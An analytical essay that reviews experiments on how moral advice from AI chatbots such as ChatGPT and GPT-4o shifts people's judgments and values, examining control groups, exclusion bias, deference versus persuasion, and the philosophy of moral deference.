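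When ChatGPT was the source, only 25% of people approved of the sacrifice after reading advice against it, so at most 25% can have been doing the opposite of what they read. Followers must therefore make up between 38% and 63% of people.

These figures don't show which direction of advice did the work. The contrast is the sum of two effects:

contrast = (approval after advice for − approval without advice) + (approval without advice − approval after advice against).

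The experiment had no group without advice, so we don't know how much of the 38-point difference came from each kind of advice. The advice for the sacrifice accounts for all of it if 25% of the participants would have approved without any advice, and the advice against accounts for all of it if 63% would have. At 44%, each accounts for half, and at 15%, both kinds of advice raised approval. Krügel and colleagues mention earlier surveys in which most people opposed pushing the man. If fewer than half of their own participants would have approved without advice, the advice for the sacrifice raised approval by at least 13 points.

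Asking people how they would have answered without advice is no substitute for a control group, because the advice can influence their answer to that question too. In a study by Krügel and colleagues, 80% of participants said that they would have given the same verdict without advice, but these hypothetical verdicts differed sharply depending on which advice the person had read.

### Leaving people out after the advice

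A more serious weakness of the footbridge percentages is that they cover only 767 (41%) of the 1,851 people Krügel and colleagues recruited. After giving their verdicts, participants had to identify who had advised them and whether the advice was for or against the sacrifice, and the researchers excluded everyone who got either question wrong. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since advice that people misread is unlikely to influence them in the intended way. The researchers had also committed to it in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the results.

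Excluding people who misreport what the advice said can bias the comparison. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of the experiment, but they may not stay comparable if exclusion depends on how people responded to the advice. For example, someone who skimmed the advice and has just approved of the sacrifice may assume that the advice approved of it too. That person would be kept in the group whose advice approved of the sacrifice and excluded from the group whose advice opposed it.

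Suppose 400 people read advice for the sacrifice and 400 read advice against it, but the advice influences nobody. In both groups, 40% approve. Suppose also that people pass the questions half the time if their verdict matches the advice and a quarter of the time if it doesn't.

| | Advised for | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the sacrifice | 160 | 160 |
| Disapprove | 240 | 240 |
| Approve and pass the questions | 80 | 40 |
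| Disapprove and pass the questions | 60 | 120 |
| Approval among those who pass | 57% | 25% |

The exclusion alone creates a contrast of 32 points. About 38% of participants pass, close to the real 41%. I invented the pass rates, so the example does not show that exclusion created a contrast in the real study.

 

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, for example if people who reject advice remember it best. Reporting the verdicts of all 1,851 participants would have shown how much the exclusion affected the result. If the advice had no effect on the excluded participants, and the same share of every group passed, the contrast for ChatGPT across all participants would be about 16 points instead of 38.

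A replication that uses the same filter does not help show that the advice caused the shift. In the follow-up, approval was 70% versus 27% with ChatGPT as the source and 75% versus 18% with the moral advisor, very close to the original result. But Krügel and colleagues again analysed only the people who answered both questions correctly (1,269 this time), and again had no group without advice.

### An experiment with a control group

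Wolff's first study supplies the missing group. Wolff randomly assigned 1,168 people, mostly students, to advice labelled as coming from an AI, the same advice labelled as coming from a human expert, or no advice. They judged nine dilemmas, and chance decided for each one whether the advice was utilitarian or deontological. Wolff then dropped one dilemma on which nearly everybody agreed. Converted into percentages for a typical person and dilemma, the statistical model gives these shares of deontological choices:

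| Advice | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 56% | 57% |
| Utilitarian | 42% | 44% |

Without advice, the share was 42%. Deontological advice therefore moved choices by about 14 points, while utilitarian advice hardly moved them, although the uncertainty allows for an effect of about 5 points from the AI's utilitarian advice. If Wolff had compared only the two advised groups, Wolff would have found a clear difference but could not have known that the deontological advice produced nearly all of it.

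Wolff also reports that people followed the advice in 54.8% of cases when it came from the AI and 54.1% when it came from the human. These figures sound like majorities, but people who ignore randomly chosen advice will match it half the time. If both kinds of advice are equally common,

share who match the advice = 50% + half the directional contrast,

so the contrasts were only about 10 and 8 points.

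The raw choices support the asymmetry. Each advised group received a mixture of both kinds of advice, so if the two kinds pulled equally hard, its overall choices should have resembled the control group's. In five of the six moral dilemmas, both advised groups made more deontological choices than the control group. In the lifeboat case, for example, the shares were 37% and 38% against 26%. (The other two dilemmas in the analysis, such as whether to take a train or a bus, had no moral content, so "deontological" is merely a label for one of the options there.)

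This is hard to reconcile with the footbridge results, where advice for the sacrifice probably raised approval by at least 13 points. Wolff suggests that reasons for a utilitarian choice may backfire by drawing attention to the harm. However, Krügel and colleagues' advice also gave reasons, and it worked about as well when they were left out. The difference could also come from the dilemmas, the participants, or the fact that Krügel and colleagues, unlike Wolff, excluded people who misremembered the advice.

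Wolff found that deontological advice raised the share of deontological choices by 14 points and utilitarian advice raised it by 0. Utilitarian advice may have no effect. Or reading any moral advice may raise the share by 7 points, because it gets people to think about rules and harm, and each kind of advice may then shift the share another 7 points in its own direction. A group that read a text about the dilemma without a recommendation would help distinguish these explanations. Its share of deontological choices should be about 42% if utilitarian advice has no effect, and about 49% if reading about the dilemma has an effect by itself.

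### Giving the same person both kinds of advice

Wolff's participants saw utilitarian advice on some dilemmas and deontological advice on others, so advice on one case may have affected their answers to the next. The cadets who judged the wartime dilemma received two opposing recommendations about a single case. Designs like these save participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what they cost when half the participants get the two conditions in one order and half in the other:

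average of both rounds = true effect + half the carryover gap.

The carryover gap is the difference between what the first condition leaves behind in one order and what it leaves behind in the other. If everyone is equally more tired in the second round, the gap is zero and the comparison is not biased. Moral advice with a lasting effect does bias it. Suppose advice for Dana's extra shift produces ratings 10 points higher than advice against it, and each kind still moves ratings 4 points in its own direction during the second round. The first round gives the correct contrast of 10. In the second, the people now reading advice for the shift are 4 points lower because of what they read before, and the others are 4 points higher, so the contrast is only 2. The average of the two rounds is 6, and this underestimate grows the longer the effect of the advice lasts.

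Researchers often test for carryover and use both rounds if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that under mild conditions this test is less likely to detect carryover than a first-round comparison is to detect an equally large effect of the advice, so finding no carryover is only weak evidence that there is none. Using both rounds can make the estimate much more precise, however. In a study of how question wording affects support for welfare spending, it cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. For moral advice, it is safest to base the main result on the first round, which is an ordinary randomised experiment.

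### What each control group isolates

Suppose five groups each start with an average rating of 30 for Dana's extra shift, and then rate it again:

| What happens between the ratings | Final average | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 33 | With the group's own first rating | +3 |
| Neutral conversation with an AI | 38 | With no advice | +5 |
| AI advises taking the shift | 48 | With the neutral conversation | +10 |
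| AI advises keeping the promise | 30 | With the neutral conversation | −8 |
| Human gives the same advice to take the shift | 50 | With the AI's advice to take it | +2 |

People whom the AI advised to take the shift moved 18 points. Drift and second thoughts would have produced 3 of those points, and simply discussing the case with an AI would have produced another 5. The recommendation and its arguments account for the remaining 10. The 5 points count as influence if the question is what happens when people consult chatbots about moral problems, but not if it is how much force a recommendation has.

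A neutral conversation is hard to arrange. Even a chatbot that never recommends anything may favour one side by asking how Dana's friend would feel or how badly Dana needs the money. Independent raters could read the conversations and judge whether they favour one side. A conversation about an unrelated subject avoids this problem, but it controls only for time and contact with the AI, not for thinking about the case.

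The group with opposite advice shows whether people respond to what the advice recommends. If both kinds of advice had moved people up by 10 points, the content would hardly matter. In this example, the directional contrast is 18 points, and comparison with the neutral group shows that 10 come from one kind of advice and 8 from the other. The first advised group's total movement is also 18 points, but it has different components.

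A human advisor provides a benchmark for the AI. Equal results don't show that either had any influence, since two advisors without influence would also produce equal results. A difference that falls short of statistical significance doesn't establish equality either. Krügel and colleagues describe the effects of the two sources as almost the same, but in the footbridge dilemma the contrast was 17 points larger for the moral advisor, with a p-value of 0.054, and in the follow-up it was 14 points larger when the advice came with reasons. In both experiments, as in Wolff's, people read the same text under different labels. This isolates the effect of the stated source, but leaves out whatever a real human advisor would have said differently.

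## Does a shift show that people were convinced, or that they deferred?

Suppose Leo and Mia both rate Dana's extra shift at 30, read a chatbot's recommendation of 80, and end at 50. Each has a weight of advice of 0.4. The chatbot had pointed out that the friend has two brothers who could help with the move. Mia had not considered this, and it convinced her. Leo skimmed the reply, assumed the chatbot had thought harder about the matter than he had, and moved the slider. He deferred, meaning that he changed his judgment because the advisor recommended it and not because he found the reasons good. A control group would not distinguish the two cases, since the advice caused both shifts.

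The difference matters if a software fault turns out to have made the chatbot recommend 80 to everyone. Leo then loses his only reason for changing his answer, while Mia keeps hers, because the brothers can still carry boxes. It also matters if another friend, who has no brothers, asks for help next month. Mia can work out what has changed, but Leo has to consult the chatbot again.

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people are convinced by advice or defer to it. They define deference as treating the recommendation itself as a weighty reason, so a person can partly defer and partly be convinced. (Some philosophers reserve the word for cases in which the recommendation overrides everything else.) They looked for two signs of deference. If people defer to advisors they consider credible, they should shift their judgments further for a trusted advisor than for a distrusted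 one. And if they are responding to the recommendation itself, they should shift about as far without reasons as with them.

### Trusting an advisor and following one

In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o had written for either the egoistic or the altruistic option. Half the participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and half believed it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Everyone answered once, after reading the advice, on the slider from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic).

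People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points more egoistically than people who read altruistic advice, and labeling the advice as ChatGPT's or a philosopher's made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy. However, judging by the reported test statistics, the effect of the advice could plausibly have differed between the labels by about 10 points in either direction, which is not much smaller than the effect itself.

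The second experiment is a better test because it gave people strong grounds for distrust. Landes and colleagues told 490 participants that they were helping to evaluate an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was actually GPT-4o with secret instructions. It gave half of them useful answers to their questions and the rest useless ones. For example, it advised someone whose teammates were shirking to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. After two such exchanges, participants rated the useful version's quality at 38 and the useless version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50.

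AdviceAI then appeared to advise on a dilemma that participants had already judged at the start, either the one about the laptop or one about a used car. This time both versions gave the same competent advice. The published model implies these average shifts, where positive numbers are altruistic:

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After egoistic advice | After altruistic advice | Gap between the two |
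|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | −17.6 | +6.2 | 23.8 |
| Useless | −17.6 | +11.5 | 29.1 |

The system with the absurd record was, if anything, slightly more influential. Given the uncertainty, its record may have narrowed the gap by about 5 points, but not by much more. This is good evidence that people did not simply follow the advisor they rated higher. It doesn't show that they ignored credibility, because the final advice also gave them evidence about AdviceAI. After reading it, participants raised their rating of the useless version from −33 to about 1. They still rated the useful version 30 points higher and said they would be more willing to follow it.

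*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) also found that trust predicted little. At Kobe University, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over judged the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem, then read a ChatGPT argument against their judgment. After reading it, 32% reversed their judgment in the lever case and 37% in the footbridge case. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who would reverse. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse in both cases. In the lever case, so were people with low confidence.

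Those predictors fit both explanations. Someone who is unsure has more reason to listen to an argument and more reason to lean on an advisor. In the footbridge case, older people who reversed their answer had also done worse on nearly all the cognitive tests than older people who did not. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these people used the chatbot to spare themselves effort, but they may instead have weighed the argument and failed to think of a reply. The experimenter had also reminded each participant of their first answer and asked them to read the counterargument aloud, which hinted fairly strongly that they might be expected to change their answer. Without a control group, nobody can say how many reversals came from that hint or from ordinary wavering.

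People describe AI advisors much less favourably than these shifts suggest. In four experiments with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. They trusted utilitarian advisors least, whether AI or human. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human.

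Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar bias when people had to guess who had written a justification. Participants agreed less with judgments they believed were an AI's, whoever had actually made them. The direction of causation is uncertain, since people may have guessed "AI" because they disliked the answer. Either way, a survey showing widespread distrust of moral advice from machines is weak evidence that the advice has no effect.

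### Taking the reasons away

In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons AdviceAI gave and kept its earlier answers useful throughout. All 663 participants received egoistic advice. One group read the same arguments as before, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Another read a recommendation to take the higher price without any reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral retelling of the dilemma. The last group read that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

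The bare recommendation moved people 7 points toward the egoistic option, while the absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer, though not blindly. On their account, people check advice for obvious faults and follow it if it "seems good enough". The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that result.

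Krügel and colleagues obtained a similar result in their footbridge follow-up, which also tested bare recommendations. These are the approval rates when the named source was ChatGPT:

| ChatGPT's advice | Approved after advice for the sacrifice | Approved after advice against it | Directional contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

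The recommendation without arguments had the larger effect, though the 11-point gap could easily be chance. Adding arguments also didn't increase the effect when the advice came from a "moral advisor". In *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, Krügel and colleagues therefore suggest that advice from any source may offer people an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone who has to choose between killing one person and letting five die may be glad to let an advisor decide.

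One experiment points the other way. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people in Russia answer 18 moral dilemmas aloud after hearing other answers. One group heard only the verdicts of a supposed AI, which was really recordings in a robotic voice. Another heard the same voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A third heard six actors, posing as fellow participants on a video call, give unanimous answers. Each group had about 40 people. Those who heard the AI's reasons conformed about as much as those who heard the human majority, and considerably more than those who heard only the AI's verdicts (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations).

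That would be strong counter-evidence if the measure were clear. Venerina and colleagues scored each person's distance from a set of reference answers and treated a small distance as conformity, but they write that the reference answers came from the control group. Taken literally, this means that the people who conformed most were those who answered most like people who had heard no advice. Perhaps they meant the opposite of the control group's answers. Until that is settled, the experiment justifies little more than repeating the comparison with spoken advice and more dilemmas.

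Participants in the same experiment also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% in the group that heard only its verdicts. So a person may say what the others expect without being convinced or deferring. An experimenter who records only answers given in front of others will mistake some of this for a change of judgment. The problem seems smaller with AI advisors, presumably because few people worry about embarrassing themselves in front of a recording.

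### Is "deference" the right conclusion?

Reasons may still matter even though the difference was not significant. Landes and colleagues report an average shift of 8.4 points across the two groups. The group given only a recommendation moved about 7 points, so the group given sensible reasons must have moved about 10. Based on the published test statistics, the true advantage of reasons could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 7 points. An advantage of 7 points would mean that reasons double the effect of a recommendation.

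An equivalence test would have been the right check, and this experiment would have failed it. In such a test, the researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, say 2 points, and claims equality only if the whole plausible range for the difference falls within that limit.

The footbridge data more tightly limit how much arguments could have mattered. If the eight groups were about equal in size, arguments could plausibly have added only about 3 points to ChatGPT's directional contrast. But Krügel and colleagues excluded people who misremembered the advice, and a one-line recommendation is probably easier to remember than an argument, so the exclusions may have affected the two kinds of advice differently.

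The reasons may also have been too weak to show how much reasons can influence people. The sensible arguments in the third experiment were the egoistic ones from the first, where participants had rated the quality of egoistic advice at only 39 out of 100, against 79 for altruistic advice. Even the bare recommendation included the main reason for selling to the stranger, since it told people to "sell the laptop for more money", and everyone already knew about the $300 from the dilemma. Adding that $100 is useful can't have been news to many. A fair test would need a consideration that participants had overlooked, like the two brothers in Dana's case.

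Even if advice shifted people equally with and without reasons, that would not show that they deferred, because a bare recommendation can start people thinking. Someone who reads "sell it to the stranger" may ask why anyone would say that, remember that the uncle is well off, and change their mind for that reason rather than out of deference. Participants who read sensible reasons did report more rethinking than those who read none, which counts slightly against this explanation. But they did not shift significantly further, so their reports may be weak evidence of what moved them.

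Equal shifts can come from different processes. Mia, for example, might follow good reasons when she gets them and fall back on the recommendation when she doesn't, moving 20 points either way. An experimenter who removes the reasons and sees the same shift will conclude that they had no effect on her, even though they alone moved her when she had them. Removing the reasons shows what they contributed only if nothing else takes their place, and here the recommendation does.

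Even if a larger experiment found that reasons double the shift, this would not show that the reasons convinced people. Some might have moved because the reasons made the advisor seem competent. One of Venerina and colleagues' participants, who had heard the AI justify its answers, said in an interview that the AI knew more about morality than he did. Fluent ethical vocabulary may encourage people to defer even if they could not repeat the argument an hour later.

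Neither Landes and colleagues nor Krügel and colleagues included a comparison with reasons given without a recommendation. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, came close to providing one, though their study did not involve AI. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. Reading only opposing reasons made people more likely to change their decision than reading only supporting ones, but the effect was consistently small. People's first decisions predicted their final ones far better than the reasons did.

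Reasons alone therefore seem weak, which makes it more believable that they added little to AdviceAI's recommendation. Overall, the evidence favours Landes and colleagues' view that a recommendation can influence people by itself. It is still unclear how much of an ordinary shift is deference, especially because Landes and colleagues' third experiment used only egoistic advice on everyday dilemmas and Krügel and colleagues used only the footbridge dilemma. A more direct test would be to discredit the advisor after people have changed their judgments, for example by revealing that a coin toss had decided which side it would argue for. People should then move back towards their original judgments if they had deferred, but not if they had been convinced.

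### Advice that suits what people already think

Stanley and colleagues also found that participants rated reasons for their original choice more favourably than reasons against it. People can therefore be convinced by advice without weighing its reasons evenly. They may examine the reasons carefully and still accept mainly the ones that suit them.

Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested whether people treat an AI's verdicts the same way. In three experiments with 804 participants, an AI system flagged an official for statistically unusual decisions. It might flag a loan manager for rejecting same-sex couples, a liberal concern, or a judge for ruling too often against polluters, a conservative one. Participants said whether they trusted the verdict and whether the official should be investigated.

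In the first experiment, a participant with average politics for the sample was 0.59 standard deviations less willing to act on a verdict that suited conservatives than on one that suited liberals. The samples leaned left, so the average participant was mildly liberal. The gap was 0.90 for someone one unit further left on the standardised political scale and 0.28 for someone one unit further right. Liberals were more partial than conservatives, the opposite of what Liu and Moore had expected. In the third experiment, people with a favourable view of AI trusted its verdicts more but were not detectably more willing to act on them. Support for gay rights or environmental protection predicted both trust and willingness to act, at least when the verdict favoured that cause.

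These measure acceptance rather than influence. Someone who already wanted the loan manager investigated, and approves of the AI for saying the same, has not changed their judgment.

To test whether welcome advice moves people further, an experimenter has to give welcome and unwelcome advice to people who start with the same judgment. The results so far depend on how one counts movement. In Wolff's everyday dilemmas, people switched more readily to the altruistic side. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, egoistic advice produced larger shifts, averaging 22 points compared with 15, when movement in either direction was counted.

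The slider's limited range explains at least some of the disagreement. In the third experiment, first answers to these dilemmas averaged 25, which leaves 25 points of room above and 75 below. If first answers in the second experiment were similar, and the advice always recommended the extreme option, the net shifts in the table above give egoistic advice a weight of about 0.23 and altruistic advice about 0.36. Altruistic advice would then be more influential, as in Wolff's data. The assumption about the extremes is generous, but the calculation shows that "people follow advice that fits their values" can be true when influence is measured by weight of advice, even if it is false when measured by points moved.

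### How much weight does moral advice deserve?

When two judges are equally good at estimating a fact, the statistical benchmark for weight of advice is one half. Moral philosophers disagree about whether moral advice has any such benchmark, and part of their disagreement is about deference itself.

Alison Hills, one of the best-known critics of moral deference, argues that morality requires understanding as well as correct verdicts. Without that understanding, a person who has been told that Dana should keep her promise can't explain why, or tell whether the answer would change if the friend had other helpers. When they act on the verdict, they are not responding to what makes the act right. Robert Howell imagines an app that reliably answers moral questions, and argues that a person who lived by it would lack the virtues, however well they behaved. Roger Crisp also objects to deference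 on grounds of virtue. Landes and colleagues share these worries and add that language models produce their advice from statistical patterns in text, not from any commitment to getting morality right. How the advice was produced matters a good deal in Leo's case but not in Mia's, because she judged the point about the brothers for herself.

Defenders of deference reply that our mistakes harm other people. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that if someone else is more likely to be right about whether an action would wrong others, refusing to defer puts those people at needless risk. Having worked it out for oneself seems a poor justification to offer the victim. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that asking friends for moral advice is ordinary and often admirable, for example when we suspect that self-interest is clouding our judgment.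 Dana, who wants the money, may be the wrong person to decide alone. The missing commitment may not matter, since a thermometer has none either and we rely on it because it is accurate.

The last reply works only if we can check the advisor's accuracy. We can check a thermometer against other thermometers, but we have no comparable standard for moral advice. A critic can therefore accept Enoch's argument and still deny that it justifies deferring to any existing chatbot.

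A related debate concerns disagreement between equals. According to the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga defends in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), if you think someone is as likely as you to be right about a question, then learning that they disagree should leave you equally confident in your answer and theirs. In David Christensen's example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different results, and neither is justified in assuming that the other made the mistake.

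For a yes-or-no question, a simple calculation shows how this depends on the advisor. Suppose someone is 70% sure that Dana should keep her promise, and an advisor who is right with probability r tells them that she should not. If the advisor's errors are independent of theirs,

new odds = old odds × (1 − r) / r.

If the advisor is right 70% of the time, the person should end at 50%, as the equal-weight view requires. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, they should end at about 21%, on the other side of the question. If the advisor is right 50% of the time, they should stay at 70%, because the advice is no more informative than a coin toss.

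Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the quality of the reasoning. If one friend divided the bill correctly and the other did not, the first has better reason to keep their answer, even if no outside evidence shows them who is right. Elga sees a difficulty in applying the view to moral controversies, because people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither may regard the other as equally reliable.

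The calculation also concerns confidence, whereas Dana's slider measures acceptability. Someone who answers 30 and learns that an equally good judge answered 80 should perhaps be torn between the two answers. Moving to 55 instead expresses a settled view that taking the shift is moderately acceptable, which neither of them held. So even someone who accepts the principle of equal weight has reason to doubt that a weight of 0.5 on an acceptability slider represents it.

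These views lead to different verdicts on the same score. For Hills, a weight of 0.1 can be too high if it comes from deference, and a weight of 1 can be proper if the person saw that the reasons were good. For Enoch, a weight of 0.1 can be too low if the advisor is more reliable and someone else would suffer from a mistake. On the equal-weight view, the right score depends on how reliable the advisor is compared with the user, and a low score is stubborn only if the two are equally reliable. We can't judge the average of 0.20 in Oleksa's Leiden experiment on any of these views without knowing more about why people shifted or how good the advice was.

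They should agree on at least one case. The original ChatGPT argued for either side of the trolley problem when Krügel and colleagues varied the wording. Its recommendation on this question is therefore about as reliable as chance and deserves no weight, so only its arguments could justify a change of mind. Yet in the follow-up, the two groups still differed by 54 points when they received a recommendation without arguments. Even if the exclusions inflated that figure, any part of it that came from deference was unjustified.

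## Do shifted judgments mean changed values, and do they last?

Even Mia, whom the chatbot convinced, may value loyalty as much as before, since she learned only that the friend has other helpers. If she had instead come to put money above friends, the change should still be visible weeks later and carry over to cases the chatbot never mentioned, such as choosing between overtime and visiting a friend in the hospital. She should also be less likely to turn up when a friend needs her on a working day.

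Each of these signs can mislead on its own. People may repeat a verdict two weeks later because they remember giving it. A conversation about careers may make someone think about ambition for ten minutes and affect whatever they answer next. People also act differently for reasons unrelated to their values, such as being asked at the right moment. A single verdict can have very little connection to anything lasting, as with the cadets who reversed theirs after opposite advice.

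### Separating two inclinations

Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski borrowed from memory research in 2013, uses ten matched pairs of dilemmas to estimate a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, illustrate it with a driver who can avoid a young mother and her child only by swerving into someone else. In the incongruent version, the driver would swerve into an old lady, which would produce the better outcome but break the rule against harm. In the congruent version, the driver would swerve into a group of children, which would produce the worse outcome and also break the rule.

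The model assumes that a person follows the best overall outcome with probability U. When they don't, they reject the harm as such with probability D, and otherwise they accept it. This gives two equations:

share of congruent harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

share of incongruent harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and the second then gives D:

U = congruent harms rejected − incongruent harms rejected

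D = incongruent harms rejected / (1 − U).

Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, gave nine of the ten pairs to 1,010 people. Participants rejected 76.1% of the congruent harms and 43.2% of the incongruent ones. For the whole group, U is therefore 0.761 − 0.432, or 0.33, and D is 0.432/0.671, or 0.64.

The method can distinguish changes that look identical on the incongruent dilemmas. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot and afterwards rejects one more incongruent harm than before:

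| | Congruent harms rejected | Incongruent harms rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| After, first possibility | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| After, second possibility | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

In the first case the person mainly cares less about outcomes, and in the second they care more about the rule. But the two cases differ by only one answer, to one congruent dilemma. Kunnari and colleagues split the dilemmas into halves and checked how well a person's scores on one half predicted their scores on the other. On a scale where 1 means no measurement error, the reliability was about 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, which is far too low to describe an individual. Measurement error matters less when comparing the averages of large groups, because much of it cancels out.

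Since D is calculated from U, the two scores are also less independent than they are in theory. To change only one score, an influence would have to shift the answers to both kinds of dilemma by just the right amounts.

### Twenty dilemmas and two chatbots

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used process dissociation to test whether users adopt a chatbot's moral principles. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one arguing from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first study, 124 people judged the twenty dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. They exchanged about 49 messages with the chatbot on average, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks after the discussions, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

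These are the average scores, in standard deviations:

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. These are large effects for one session with a chatbot. Random assignment rules out regression to the mean as the cause, but because both groups talked to a chatbot, it is unclear how much each chatbot contributed to the differences.

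Lyu and colleagues write that the effects remained strong "with only slight decay". That is fair for the utilitarian scores, which kept about three-quarters of the original difference, but less so for the deontological scores, where the difference shrank by about two-fifths. With 124 people, the true deontological difference at two weeks could plausibly be as small as 0.2.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. The design gives little support for this, because the dilemmas people judged at the end were the same twenty they had discussed. One of the incongruent dilemmas in the standard set asks whether to kill the young Adolf Hitler to prevent the Second World War. Someone who answered yes after discussing it with a chatbot could easily remember that answer two weeks later. The researchers chose the two-week gap partly to limit such carryover,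 and it probably did, but vivid cases with yes-or-no answers are easier to remember than points on a slider. The study therefore shows that the verdicts lasted, but it can't show whether people would have applied the principle behind them to a dilemma they hadn't discussed.

### From dilemmas to policies

The second study comes closer to testing transfer and, unlike the first, included people who had no chatbot. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with the deontological chatbot, discuss them with the utilitarian one, or judge them alone. Compared with people who judged alone, those who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination and 0.75 lower on utilitarian inclination. Those who used the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination but did not differ significantly on deontological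 inclination.

This differs from Wolff's result, in which utilitarian advice hardly moved choices. A conversation about every dilemma may shift judgments where a short text did not. Or the scoring may explain part of the difference, since Wolff counted choices on conflict cases, while process dissociation also uses congruent ones. Either way, it now looks doubtful that people simply resist utilitarian advice.

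All three groups then read eleven policies that an imaginary local government might introduce, such as compulsory organ donation, legal prostitution and a ban on most private gun ownership. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot, by raising deontological inclination, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all eleven. The estimated effects on agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 points. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

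These are indirect effects, and they are weaker evidence than they sound. For each policy,

indirect effect = change in inclination due to the chatbot × difference in policy view for each unit of inclination.

For the policy on abortion rights, the chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.63, and people one unit higher on that inclination must have agreed with the policy about 0.83 points less. Multiplying the two gives −0.52. Random assignment justifies a causal reading of only the first figure. Religious people, for example, may reject more harms in the dilemmas and also be less supportive of abortion rights. The second figure and the product would then be negative even if the chatbot had changed nobody's view of abortion. Comparing the groups' average policy ratings would avoid this problem, but the main article doesn't include that comparison. The low reliability of individual scores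 is also a problem, because the second figure depends on differences between individuals.

Participants may also have discussed the subjects of some policies just before rating them. According to Kunnari and colleagues, the standard set of dilemmas includes cases about abortion, torture and a risky vaccine. If Lyu and colleagues used that set, their policies on abortion, the torture of terrorists and mandatory vaccination covered the same subjects. The two largest indirect effects on agreement were for abortion (−0.52) and vaccination (−0.44).

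People may also have become less favourable to nearly everything because they had got used to refusing. In all twenty dilemmas the deontological answer is that the harmful act is not appropriate, so the deontological chatbot argued for "no" throughout the session. The utilitarian chatbot had reason to argue for "yes" in half of them. Participants then had eleven proposals to accept or refuse. Lyu and colleagues predicted the result for a different reason, which was that people who fear doing wrong prefer to leave existing policies alone. Adding proposals that forbid a harm, such as a new ban on torture, would help to separate the explanations. Participants should welcome such a ban if they have come to care more about rules against harm, but not if they have merely got used to refusing.

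### Measuring values directly

People's values can only be inferred from their judgments about dilemmas and policies. Rahman and colleagues asked about values directly, using a questionnaire in their study of advice written after AI conversations. After each of three dilemmas, their 200 participants read a new set of short portraits of people with various aims and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person resembled them. The main score was the importance of personal aims, such as success and independence, minus that of social aims, such as security and care for others. For the second dilemma only, most participants talked to a chatbot, while the control group read a fixed passage.

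Although the chatbots' instructions ruled out recommendations and named no values, the conversations shifted people's priorities toward personal aims by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than reading the passage did (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from higher ratings of success and power, and people did not report caring much less about others. The portraits had nothing to do with the dilemma, and in that respect this is the best evidence so far that the effect transfers well beyond the case under discussion.

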